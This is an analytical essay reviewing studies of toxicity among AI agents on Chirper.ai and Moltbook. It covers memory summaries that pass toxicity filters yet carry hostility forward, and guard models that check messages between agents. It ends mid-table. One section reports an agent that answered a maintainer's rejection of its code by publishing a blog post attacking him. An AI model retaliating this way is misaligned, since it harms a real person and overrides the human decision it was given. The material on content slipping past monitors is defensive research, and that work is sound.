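Across agents, the correlation between provoked and unprovoked toxicity was −0.814. Coppolillo and colleagues infer that some agents are toxic mainly in reaction to toxic posts, while others are toxic without provocation. They suggest controlling what the first group reads and checking what the second writes.

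Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. Toxic replies to toxic posts count in the numerator of ITRR and the denominator of STRR, so each additional one raises ITRR and lowers STRR. For example, a group of agents might each have answered one toxic post and nine others, and written a single toxic reply. An agent's ITRR is 1 and its STRR is 0 if that reply went to the toxic post, and the values are reversed if it went to one of the others. The correlation among these agents is exactly −1, even if the toxic replies were distributed at random.

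STRR is also misleading for a single agent. Suppose 4 of an agent's 20 replies to toxic posts are toxic, as are 18 of its 180 replies to non-toxic posts. Its ITRR is 4/20, or 0.20, and its STRR is 18/22, or 0.82. The high STRR makes the agent seem to need little provocation, but it is twice as likely to be toxic when replying to a toxic post (20%) as to a non-toxic one (10%). Dividing the 18 toxic replies by the 180 non-toxic posts would give a rate comparable with ITRR.

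### What the agents' prompts explain

Some agents are toxic because their creators told them to be. Coppolillo and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify whether the prompts of agents that had written toxic replies were meant to be toxic. About 68% were not. Of the rest, 61% concerned sex and 23% concerned hate, so only about 7% of all the agents that had written toxic replies were instructed to be hateful.

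This shows that toxic replies don't require toxic instructions, but it doesn't show that exposure caused them. Gemini checked the prompts for hate speech, suicidal thoughts, conspiracy theories and sexual content, and a prompt for a foul-mouthed pirate might contain none of these. There is also no matching figure for agents that never wrote a toxic reply. The threshold flags a tenth of all content, so nearly every busy agent will have written a toxic reply, and the 68% may be close to the share of harmless prompts on the whole platform.

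Coppolillo and colleagues say that most toxic replies answered toxic posts, which is harder to explain by activity. If toxic posts were a tenth of those the agents answered, and even if only half of the toxic replies were to toxic posts, a toxic reply would be nine times as likely after a toxic post as after any other post. They don't give the totals, so the real ratio is unknown, but toxic replies seem to cluster under toxic posts.

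Either influence or the agents' choice of posts could produce this clustering. According to Hashemi and Macy, agents on the platform search for posts and decide which to answer, so an agent with an aggressive personality may seek out aggressive threads. Heated topics also attract both heated posts and heated replies. Agents may also reply more often to agents that run on the same model. For example, two models might each write half the content, with toxicity rates of 2% and 18%, and their agents might answer posts from their own model 80% of the time. Replies to toxic posts would then be toxic 13.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for replies to other posts, without any influence.

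A fairer test would compare the same agent's replies to toxic and non-toxic posts on the same topic. Controlled experiments have shown that a hostile message can make other agents more toxic, so it is plausible that toxic posts on Chirper.ai have some influence on replies, but the audit can't show how much.

### Harmful content on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and resembles Reddit, with communities, threads and votes. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function*, a file from Moltbook contains instructions for the agent to return every 30 minutes, download a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. The agent reads recent posts and may then comment or write a post.

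*Form Without Function* labels 394,221 posts and 2.1 million comments from the first 40 days. The label "edgy" covers irony and mild provocation. "Manipulative" includes appeals to fear, demands for obedience and rhetoric against humans. "Malicious" covers scams, leaks of private data and instructions for abuse. The last column of the table is the third column divided by the second.

| Label | Share of all items | Comments with this label whose parent post has the same label | Ratio |
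|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39.2% | 61.0% | 1.6 |
| Edgy | 33.3% | 59.2% | 1.8 |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 29.8% | 9.6 |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 38.9% | 2.2 |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 19.9% | 2.8 |

The last three labels add up to 27.6%, the paper's figure for unsafe content. Only 3.1% of items are toxic in the narrow sense, and most of the other unsafe items are harmful but not abusive.

Nobody read most of these items; their labels came from a comparison with 44,376 posts that two experts had labelled. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) dates those posts to January 27–31. A model converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers sorted the posts with each label into 20 clusters. Every other item then received the label of the nearest cluster, so the whole analysis depends on examples from the platform's first days.

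The method also seems not to separate a text's subject from its tone. It rated only 0.22% of political items as safe, which would mean that agents almost never mentioned a government or a policy neutrally. The paper's figures also don't quite match. Its breakdown by topic implies about 53,000 toxic items, or 2.1%, but it reports a total of 78,110.

### Whether toxic comments follow toxic posts

*Form Without Function* reports that only 29.8% of toxic comments appear under toxic posts, while 61.0% of safe comments appear under safe posts. It infers that commenters often introduce the toxicity themselves instead of reacting to the post. This is true of many toxic comments, since about 70% reply to posts with other labels.

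But the comparison doesn't account for how rare toxic posts are. If comments were unrelated to their posts, about 3% of toxic comments would appear under toxic posts. The actual share is nearly ten times that, while the corresponding ratio for safe comments is only 1.6. Of the five labels, "toxic" therefore has the strongest link between post and comment. The ratios are rough because the shares combine posts with comments, and a few toxic posts with very long threads could distort them.

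As on Chirper.ai, such a link doesn't prove influence, because a comment that repeats some of the post's words tends to fall into the same cluster anyway. Similarly, Detoxify gave polite agents higher toxicity scores when they quoted the insults they were answering.

*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) found a similar pattern in political propaganda, using GPT-4o-mini to label 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments. Under posts with political propaganda, 6.6% of the comments were also political propaganda, compared with 2.1% under posts that were neither political nor propaganda. Still, 69% of the comments under political propaganda were neither political nor propaganda.

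### Ten accounts and a fifth of the harm

According to *Form Without Function*, ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items. The most prolific repeated nearly identical text thousands of times. Two others wrote almost nothing but harmful items (99.1% and 93.9%). Another six had similar harmful shares, between 63.5% and 65.4%. This would be consistent with one owner running several copies of an agent, though the paper doesn't test this.

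By the paper's figures, banning these ten accounts would lower the harmful share of items only from 27.6% to about 25%. They wrote about 11% of all items, and only about half of those were harmful.

Other agents did little to discourage the ten accounts, which received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. *The Moltbook Files* cites evidence that agents shift their content towards what gets upvotes, so votes like these could encourage similar content.

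Changes to the agents' instructions had much clearer effects. When Moltbook limited how much new agents could do, their first-day activity fell by 88%. When it added a checklist instruction not to post just because some time had passed, daily posts dropped by almost half. General advice to upvote good posts had no visible effect until Moltbook made upvoting a step in the checklist. A filter against cryptocurrency posts worked at first, but they came back after Moltbook relaxed other rules.

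None of these changes targeted toxicity, but they suggest that a firm posting limit would restrain accounts that flood the site better than a request to be civil would. The platform could also screen messages with a lightweight classifier before publishing them.

### Why the counts differ

Other studies arrived at quite different totals. *When Agents Talk* had a language model sort 228,684 posts and found 18.3% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched 137,485 posts for keywords. (This isn't the Zhang group that studied emergent misalignment.)

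| Study | Items labelled | Method | Broad category | Narrow category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Form Without Function* | 2.49 million posts and comments | Nearest labelled cluster | 27.6% toxic, manipulative or malicious | 3.1% toxic |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Language model | 18.3% toxic, manipulative or malicious | 3.7% toxic |
| Zhang and colleagues | 137,485 posts | Keywords | 28.7% related to safety | 0.5% anti-human |
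| Jose and colleagues | 673,127 posts | Language model | 6.3% propaganda | 1.0% political propaganda |

The 28.7% in the third row is close to the 27.6% in the first only by coincidence. The 28.7% includes every post that mentions a subject such as consciousness, security or ethics, even one that gives advice on protecting passwords.

The first two studies use the same three harmful categories, but the shares of content they class as harmful differ by about nine percentage points. Malicious content accounts for most of the gap, at 7.2% in *Form Without Function* and 1.5% in *When Agents Talk*. Manipulative content makes up 17.3% and 12.9%, respectively. A security expert checked the posts that *When Agents Talk* counts as malicious, while *Form Without Function* relied on the nearest cluster, a method that labelled almost half of all economic items malicious. *When Agents Talk* also leaves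 out comments and covers only 17 days.

The two Moltbook studies found similar shares of toxic content, 3.1% and 3.7%. Their definitions are also closer than they first appear, because *When Agents Talk* includes insults and demeaning language in a longer definition given with its results. About 3% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much of Moltbook's early content was toxic in the narrow sense. Chirper.ai has no comparable figure, because its 10% results from the choice of threshold.

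Researchers also disagree about hostility towards humans. *Form Without Function* cites one study that found it widespread and another that found toxic responses rare. Using keywords, Zhang and colleagues counted 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and 13,644 pro-human ones. Keywords miss hostility in unusual wording, but the gap is wide enough that anti-human posts were probably a small minority.

Agents may still have seen hostile posts more often than these percentages suggest. The highest-scoring post on the platform was titled "NUCLEAR WAR", and Zhang and colleagues class it as an anti-human manifesto. An agent that reads the most popular posts first would see it immediately. However, the scores are a poor guide to what agents liked, because another popular post contained working code for casting many votes at once.

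### How far people steered the agents

People could easily break Moltbook's rule against human participation, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as a network with no human users in the interaction loop. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and journalists who found that anyone could post as any agent through the unprotected database.

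Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, tried to identify human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its checklist should post at regular intervals, while one that acts whenever its owner tells it to should post irregularly. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation,

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval.

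Li classifies agents with values below 0.5 as autonomous and those with values above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

The lower limit is too strict. An agent may wake on schedule and decide each time whether to post. If it posts with probability p at each waking, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time would have a CoV of 0.71 and miss the autonomous category even with no human involved. To qualify, it would have to post at more than three quarters of its wakings.

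The upper limit can also misclassify agents. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours during the period Li studied. An agent that otherwise posted every four hours could have nine four-hour intervals and one 44-hour gap. If the gap counts as an interval, the average is 8 hours, the standard deviation is 12 hours, and the CoV is 1.5, which puts this regular agent in the human-influenced category.

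Li uses the shutdown to test the method. Afterwards, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular agents tended to have attentive owners, but not that their owners decided what they wrote. Li also reports that the autonomous share reached 47.9% in the burst after the restart, which is hard to reconcile with human-influenced agents returning first.

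Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy, since a person can set a program to post fixed text every hour. Four accounts with closely coordinated timing wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts and similar names, in 13.7% of agents. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times under 136 names. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe.

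The share of steered agents is uncertain, but the steering is well documented. It matters most when interpreting dramatic posts. Li examined six phenomena that drew attention outside the platform, including the manifestos against humanity, and couldn't trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent. A hateful manifesto on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that the model behind the account is misaligned, because the owner may have asked for it.

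Who had the idea for the manifesto makes no difference to the agents that read it. *When Agents Talk* makes this point about malicious instructions, and it applies equally to abuse. The text enters the agents' context either way, and a few people can reach thousands of agents with it.

### An agent's attack on a software maintainer

The question of who was behind a hostile text also arose when an OpenClaw agent attacked a real person. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, saw that the account was an agent and closed the proposal.

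Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, explains that matplotlib requires human involvement in new code and that he had reserved this task for beginners who wanted to learn. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping. It linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." It later published an apology but left the attack online.

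A toxicity classifier would probably have given that message a low score, since it contains no swearwords, slurs or threats. The agent attacked Shambaugh by researching him, inventing details and accusing him of prejudice. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account of the events. The news site Ars Technica then published an article that attributed AI-invented quotations to Shambaugh, and later withdrew it.

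About a week after the attack, the agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh reprints the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In one line of the statement, the operator writes that they did tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests a "not" is missing.

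The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, but an agent with these instructions could easily treat a rejection as something to fight. By xAI's account, Grok had similarly turned hateful under instructions to be blunt and not to fear giving offence.

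Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent was responsible. His best evidence is the activity log, which shows that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This makes a human author unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a short instruction from the operator, who could send messages at any time. The operator also has an obvious reason to deny responsibility. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) accordingly uses the word "allegedly" in its title to describe the agent's publication of the post.

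To support the 5%, Shambaugh says a Tsinghua University study found that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. This is evidently Li's 54.8%, which is the share of agents with irregular timing. Irregular timing doesn't mean that people wrote the agents' posts.

Moltbook may have contributed slightly to the attack. The operator said the agent had spent some time there early on. OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own SOUL.md, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added. If the agent added them after reading other agents' posts, Moltbook influenced its behaviour long after it had left. Earlier versions of the file could test this conjecture, and Shambaugh had publicly asked for them, but the operator shared only one version.

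## Toxic conversation compressed into a harmless-looking memory

An agent can carry hostile text beyond the conversation where it read it. The agent that attacked Shambaugh may have done so by editing its own personality file, though nobody has confirmed this. A more common route is the memory summary that many agent systems keep.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a summary that a toxicity classifier rates as harmless can still make later replies hostile, an effect they call memory laundering. In an invented example, someone writes that everyone who supports a new tax is a lying parasite, and the summary reads, "Heated exchange. Critics regard supporters of the tax as dishonest people who live off others." The summary contains no slurs or swearwords, but it still conveys to the next agent that the discussion is hostile and that the tax's supporters deserve contempt.

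### The same discussion with and without a hostile agent

The experiment started from 200 posts on r/politics, Reddit's forum for American politics. Wang and colleagues excluded posts that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify, so that any later toxicity would come from the agents. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then discussed each post. In the simplest arrangement, the agents wrote four messages, each replying to the one before.

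Every discussion ran twice with the same random seed. The first agent's instruction asked for a constructive contribution in one run and a hostile one in the other, and nothing else changed. Only the other agents' messages counted towards the result, because the first agent was hostile on request. For each post, the paired effect is

Δμ = average toxicity after a hostile first message − average toxicity after a constructive one.

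If the three later messages scored 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 in the hostile run and 0.001 each in the other run, Δμ would be the difference between the two averages, 0.30 − 0.001 = 0.299. The mean shift is the average of Δμ over all 200 posts. The mean shift was 0.269 − 0.001 = 0.268 when later agents could read the full transcript.

The pairing rules out the topic as an explanation, which many studies of toxic threads can't do. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), for example, reports a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of simulated messages and that of their replies, and presents this as proof that the agents influence each other.

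### Replies to summaries that pass the filter

In the next version, GPT-4o-mini also kept a running summary of fewer than 80 words. The next agent read this summary along with the message it was replying to. To measure what a monitor would miss, Wang and colleagues define the sub-threshold propagation gap. For a threshold τ, it is

SPG(τ) = average toxicity of replies when the summary scores below τ, hostile version − the same average, constructive version.

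At a threshold of 0.5, the two averages were 0.141 and 0.001, a gap of 0.140. Every summary in both versions scored below 0.5, so a monitor that checked only the summaries would have approved all of them, even though the replies in the hostile version were far more toxic.

The hostile version's summaries were still more toxic on average, however, scoring 0.085 against 0.0007 for the constructive version's. Wang and colleagues say that stricter monitoring would hardly have helped, because at least 99% of the summaries passed even at a threshold of 0.03. That figure is inconsistent with the average of 0.085. If 99% of scores were below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the average could be at most 0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.035. For the average to reach 0.085, at least 12% of the hostile version's summaries must have scored 0.03 or more. A monitor with a low threshold might therefore catch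 some of them, though it would also flag more harmless summaries.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) provides independent evidence that summaries soften what they summarise. It compared news articles with summaries by three browsers. The summaries toned down the anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed any, and introduced anger into only 2.3% of the others. This supports the first half of the laundering mechanism, but the second half, that a softened summary still makes its reader hostile, depends on the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

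### Transcript and summary as separate channels

The gap of 0.140 overstates the effect of the summary, because the next agent also saw the message it was replying to, and that message could be openly abusive. Wang and colleagues therefore varied what the later agents could read. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini in the four-message chain. The last two columns cover only the hostile version.

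| What later agents read | Mean shift | Gap at 0.5 | Toxicity of last message | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | not applicable | 0.143 | 0.93 |
| Previous message only | 0.166 | not applicable | 0.017 | 0.90 |
| Summary only | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| Previous message and summary | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 | 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the transcript spreads open toxicity, which raises the mean shift, while the summary has a hidden influence that appears mainly in the gap.

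The numbers don't support this neat division. If every summary scores below 0.5, the condition in the definition of the gap excludes nothing, and the gap should equal the mean shift over the same replies. But with the summary alone, the gap is eight times the mean shift. Either the two figures come from different sets of replies, or one of them is wrong.

The 95th percentile suggests that the mean shift of 0.012 is the doubtful figure. If 5% of the replies scored 0.68 or more, the average was at least 0.05 × 0.68, or 0.034, even if all the others scored zero. The constructive versions for which Wang and colleagues report an average were all near 0.001, so the mean shift would be about 0.033 or more. A gap of 0.097 is compatible with the percentile. The summary alone probably has an effect, but its size is uncertain until someone checks the raw scores.

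A comparison they don't emphasise is more convincing. Adding the summary to the previous message barely changed the mean shift, from 0.166 to 0.168, but raised the score of the last message in the chain from 0.017 to 0.147. The hostility had nearly died out by the fourth message without a summary, but with one it persisted about as well as it did with the full transcript. Memory seems to matter mainly because it prolongs a quarrel that would otherwise fade. Some of the hostility it preserves may come from the second and third agents, whose replies also went into the summary.

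The shape of the discussion also changes the result. Wang and colleagues tried a tree with three replies to each message and a flatter one with five. With one hostile message and the full transcript visible, the mean shift was 0.107 in the three-reply tree and 0.025 in the five-reply tree. They describe the smaller shift as dilution, because each agent also reads many polite messages.

A smaller increase in toxicity per message can still add up to more toxicity overall. The first tree has 40 messages, so if the hostile agent wrote only the opening one, the added toxicity totals 39 × 0.107, or about 4.2, compared with 3 × 0.268, or about 0.8, in the chain. The flatter tree's total is roughly the same as the chain's. With several hostile messages instead of one, the mean shift in the first tree rose to 0.225. With summaries and a single hostile message, the gap in that tree was 0.049, about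 a third of the gap in the chain.

### Cleaning before or after the summary

A developer can clean the text at several points. Wang and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-4o-mini, all with a threshold of 0.5. Two of them act before the system stores a message. One redacts a toxic message by replacing it with a placeholder, and the other has a model rewrite it politely. The stored version goes into both the transcript and the summary.

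| Defence | Mean shift | Gap at 0.5 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.93 |
| Rewrite the finished summary | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.41 |
| Leave toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.68 |
| Redact toxic messages before storage | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.26 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storage | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 0.28 |

Rewriting the finished summary removed most of the open toxicity but left a gap of 0.086, while redacting before storage reduced the gap to almost zero. Wang and colleagues infer that the timing made the difference, because a classifier no longer recognises hostile text once a model has compressed it into mild wording.

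The paper's description of its methods makes this comparison hard to interpret. The software rewrites a summary only if it scores above 0.5, and no summary did in the runs without a defence. The software should therefore have had nothing to rewrite, yet the mean shift fell by 85%. Perhaps it rewrote every summary, or the runs differed in some other way.

The third row causes a similar problem. Wang and colleagues discuss it as a method applied after compression, but their formula skips a toxic message before the summariser reads it. If the formula is correct, the method acted before compression and still left a gap of 0.103, probably because the next agent could still read the toxic message itself. Redaction before storage cleans both the transcript and the summary, so its advantage may come from cleaning both and not only from acting earlier. Separating these two effects would require cleaning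 the visible messages in every condition and varying only whether the summariser receives the original or the cleaned text.

A simpler argument for cleaning first doesn't depend on these figures. In the examples Wang and colleagues print, the hostile messages score above 0.9 and their summaries score below 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 catches the messages but misses the summaries, so it's useful only if it runs before the summariser.

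Cleaning messages before storage has also worked for a different problem. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several users and share one memory. If one user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, the agent may apply this meaning to another user's question and answer it incorrectly. In a simulated Slack workspace, such carry-over affected 57% of test runs. When a model removed personal conventions from each message before storage, the rate fell to 6%.

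The same method was much less effective for an agent that queries hospital databases, where the rate fell from 60% to 41% on one dataset and from 71% to 33% on another. That agent also stored the program code it had written, and the code still contained the convention after the text no longer did. Hostility could survive in the same way if an agent had already acted on it, for instance by adding a combative line to its personality file.

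### Filters, training and state controls on Llama

Wang and colleagues then compared defences on Llama-3.1-8B, which they could train because its parameters are public. The output filter replaces toxic messages with a placeholder. Transcript control rewrites toxic messages before they enter the transcript, and memory control rewrites toxic summaries. For DPO, they trained the model on about 4,000 pairs of calm and hostile replies.

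| Defence | Toxicity of last message | 95th percentile | Mean shift | Gap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.90 | 0.130 | 0.0149 |
| Output filter | 0.020 | 0.65 | 0.061 | 0.0143 |
| DPO | 0.060 | 0.78 | 0.061 | 0.0086 |
| Transcript control | 0.031 | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.0053 |
| Memory control | 0.080 | 0.76 | 0.081 | 0.0027 |
| Transcript and memory control | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.011 | 0.0012 |
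| Both controls and DPO | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.0014 |

Transcript control was the best single defence against open toxicity and the only one that made the worst replies much less toxic. DPO halved average toxicity but left the 95th percentile at 0.78, so the trained model was hostile less often but could still be very hostile.

The evidence for adding DPO to the two controls is weak, though Wang and colleagues say all three measures are necessary. When DPO was added, the mean shift fell from 0.011 (standard error 0.004) to 0.006 (standard error 0.003), and the gap didn't improve. A developer who rents a model and can't train it loses little by using the two controls alone.

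The evidence in the last column is weaker still. Without any defence, Llama's gap was 0.0149, about a tenth of GPT-4o-mini's. With a standard error of 0.008, this gap is less than two standard errors from zero, so ranking defences by how much they reduce it makes little sense. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to stronger safety training. But Llama's mean shift of 0.130 was not far below GPT-4o-mini's 0.168, so Llama did pick up hostility from the conversation. The experiment demonstrates memory laundering in GPT-4o-mini but only weakly suggests it in Llama.

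The output filter result should be treated with caution because Wang and colleagues' explanation of it conflicts with their technical description. They argue that the filter cleans what people see but leaves hostile text in the agents' memory, yet they describe it as replacing a toxic message before it reaches either the transcript or the summary. That is the same procedure as redaction before storage, which worked almost perfectly on GPT-4o-mini. The 95th percentile score of 0.65 is also above the filter's threshold, so at least some of the scores must come from unfiltered messages.

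The comparison therefore doesn't show that output filters fail, but it suggests checking, for any filter, which version of a blocked message the other agents receive. If the system hides the message from users but sends the original to the summariser, the filter protects only the users.

### One classifier and a short simulated thread

The experiments used Detoxify to choose which messages to clean and which pairs to use for DPO, and then to measure how toxic the results were. A defence that removes exactly what Detoxify detects will score well when Detoxify is also used to measure toxicity. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of reducing model toxicity through training data, points out that Detoxify was trained mostly on explicit abuse, and uses a second classifier for stereotypes and other implicit forms. A summary that sets "us" against "them" without swearing might score higher on such a classifier.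 If so, part of the laundering would be toxicity that Detoxify misses and a better monitor could catch.

The choice of classifier affects measured toxicity in real conversations too. *ShareChat* (2025), which collected people's conversations with commercial chatbots, applied Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool to the same messages and found substantially different toxicity rates. It also found that more toxic users received more toxic replies on every platform it covered.

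Detoxify also flags quoted insults, which may inflate the mean shift for the full transcript. This matters less when agents see only the summary, because they can't quote insults they haven't read.

Results from other simulations differ on how easily a polite model turns hostile. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents that imitated social media users wrote few toxic replies until the prompt included the users' own posts, some of which were toxic. But *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) reports that models with safety training did not naturally reply with toxic speech, even in a toxic discussion. The researchers got the behaviour they wanted only after instructing the ordinary participants to respond to toxicity. The effect evidently depends on the model and on how the prompt describes the agent's role.

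The summariser's instruction may also have helped preserve the hostility. Wang and colleagues told the model to record "the key points and tone of the discussion", so a summary that described a bitter dispute was consistent with that instruction. A further experiment could ask only for each participant's position and reasons. If the gap disappeared, developers could fix the problem by changing the instruction.

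Wang and colleagues present their work as evidence of a mechanism, not as a test of deployed systems. Four messages about politics differ greatly from the memory an agent accumulates over months. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for studying longer periods. They freeze an agent's memory at several stages, ask the same questions at each stage, and repeat every question without memory. They attribute an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content matches something the agent had stored.

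By this measure, agents became less safe as ordinary, harmless memories accumulated. The failures were mostly leaks and false promises rather than insults. In one case, a summariser merged severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 into a range, and the agent then promised £20,000 to a third employee. To test for toxicity, a researcher could fill the memory with a growing number of hostile discussions and then ask neutral questions on other subjects. No hostile message would be visible to the agent at that point, so any rise in toxicity would have to come from the memory.

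### Redacting before summarising

The rule that Wang and colleagues draw from their results is to clean the text before summarising it. It holds up despite the problems with their figures, because a classifier works best on the original wording and because cleaning at that point protects both channels. In practice, a system would

1. score each message as soon as an agent has written it,
2. redact or rewrite a toxic message before any other agent reads it,
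3. give the summariser only the cleaned version, and
4. keep the original in a log that no agent reads and no developer uses for training.

Redaction and rewriting did about equally well on GPT-4o-mini. Redaction is safer because a rewriting model, like a summariser, can soften the wording but keep the contempt. But redaction also deletes whatever else the message contained, such as a correct objection to a plan.

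Neither method affects a message that scores below the threshold, so politely worded contempt will pass the filter and reach the summary. A lower threshold catches more of these messages but also removes calm replies that quote an insult.

If a system has already summarised hostile conversations, its developer should delete those summaries and write new ones from a cleaned transcript rather than edit the old ones, because hostility is hardest to detect in a summary. Checking what the agent retrieves from memory can add some protection. A monitor built by Al-Tawaha and colleagues recognised 97.0% of the cases that led to memory-related violations in one test and 98.4% in another, before the agent replied. They didn't design it for toxicity, and these rates don't measure how often it raises false alarms.

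Summaries can also lose the rules that keep an agent polite. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress an agent's context repeatedly, with an explicit instruction to keep the safety rules. After one round, 53% of the rules remained, and after five rounds, 10% did. A rule against answering insults with insults therefore belongs in the system prompt or somewhere else the agent never compresses.

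## Guard models and checks between agents

An agent doesn't always follow the rules in its system prompt, so developers also check the messages that agents read and write. Many do this with a guard model, a separate classifier that checks whether a text complies with a content policy.

### Checks in a pipeline of four agents

Suppose a newspaper runs four agents that report on local forums. A retriever collects posts, a writer turns them into an article, a summariser shortens it, and a publisher adds a headline and puts it online. An editor asks for a piece about a new cycle lane, and one of the posts the retriever finds calls cyclists vermin.

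The newspaper could place the usual safeguards as follows:

- An input check reads the editor's request before the retriever does.
- A check at each of the three handoffs reads what one agent passes to the next.
- A final check reads the finished text before it goes online.
- A person reviews doubtful cases.
- A log keeps every original message and verdict.

The input check finds nothing because the editor's request is harmless. The check between the retriever and the writer is the first that can catch the insult. Without it, the final check may receive only a mild summary of the insult, so redaction should come before summarising.

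According to Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation*, developers can apply a filter to user inputs, tool inputs, and the outputs of models and agents. The retrieved posts would count as tool inputs. By contrast, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard meant to cover retrieved documents only where their text appears in a model's reply.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the five automatic checks wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and their errors are independent, the system stops 4.9% of harmless articles at least once (1 − 0.99^5).

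### How a guard reaches a verdict

Some guards are general-purpose language models given written instructions. The sample prompt in Google Cloud's *gemini for filtering and moderation* lists examples of unsafe inputs, such as requests to write something hateful, and the model must answer "safe" or "unsafe" in a fixed format. The model must also answer "safe" when unsure, which reduces false alarms but lets more abuse through. The newspaper could write its own policy that classifies a text as unsafe if it insults people in the article's own voice, but safe if it quotes an insult to report it.

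Other guards come with a policy learned in training. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 4 returns a safety label and a harm category, and PolyGuard also reports whether a reply was a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard requires the user to supply a policy, according to *TWGuard* (2026). The guard in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) returns a confidence score, and an administrator sets the guard's sensitivity.

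HaloGuard 2.0 is a small model with 0.8 billion parameters. It first reads a paragraph that defines safe and unsafe replies, a list of 27 categories, and the prompt. It then reads the reply one token at a time. After each token, a final layer converts the model's activations into a probability that the reply so far is unsafe. The guard flags the reply if this probability is at least 0.975 after any one token, or at least 0.70 after each of two consecutive tokens. An application can therefore stop a reply while it is still appearing on a person's screen. Messages between agents need this speed less, because the next agent can wait for the complete message.

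The policy also determines whether a guard detects toxicity at all. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the same developers, checks prompts for harmful requests. By design, a message that is only a crude insult scores near zero, because it doesn't ask for anything harmful. Between agents, this guard would block a request for malware but let plain abuse through. Google's ShieldGemma is closer to what the newspaper needs, because two of its four categories are hate speech and harassment (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026).

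A guard that reads a prompt and a reply may learn to judge only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The first version of their guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, almost 98% of the unsafe replies were unsafe from the first token, so it could do well without reading the rest of the reply. If such a guard checked messages between agents, it might flag a calm answer to an insult because of the insult.

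The developers fixed much of this by training a copy of the guard on 106,043 new replies, which included safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts, and then averaging the copy's parameters with the original's. False alarms on their six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912. In an earlier attempt, different models had written the safe and unsafe answers. That attempt raised accuracy on the pairs to 88% but hardly changed the average F1 on the six test sets, probably in part because the guard had learned to recognise each model's style.

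### Scores of the open guard models

The table gives F1 scores (0 to 100) for judging replies, compiled by Lenin and colleagues. The English score is an average over six test sets, and the last column covers one test set in 17 languages.

| Guard | Parameters | English | 17 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
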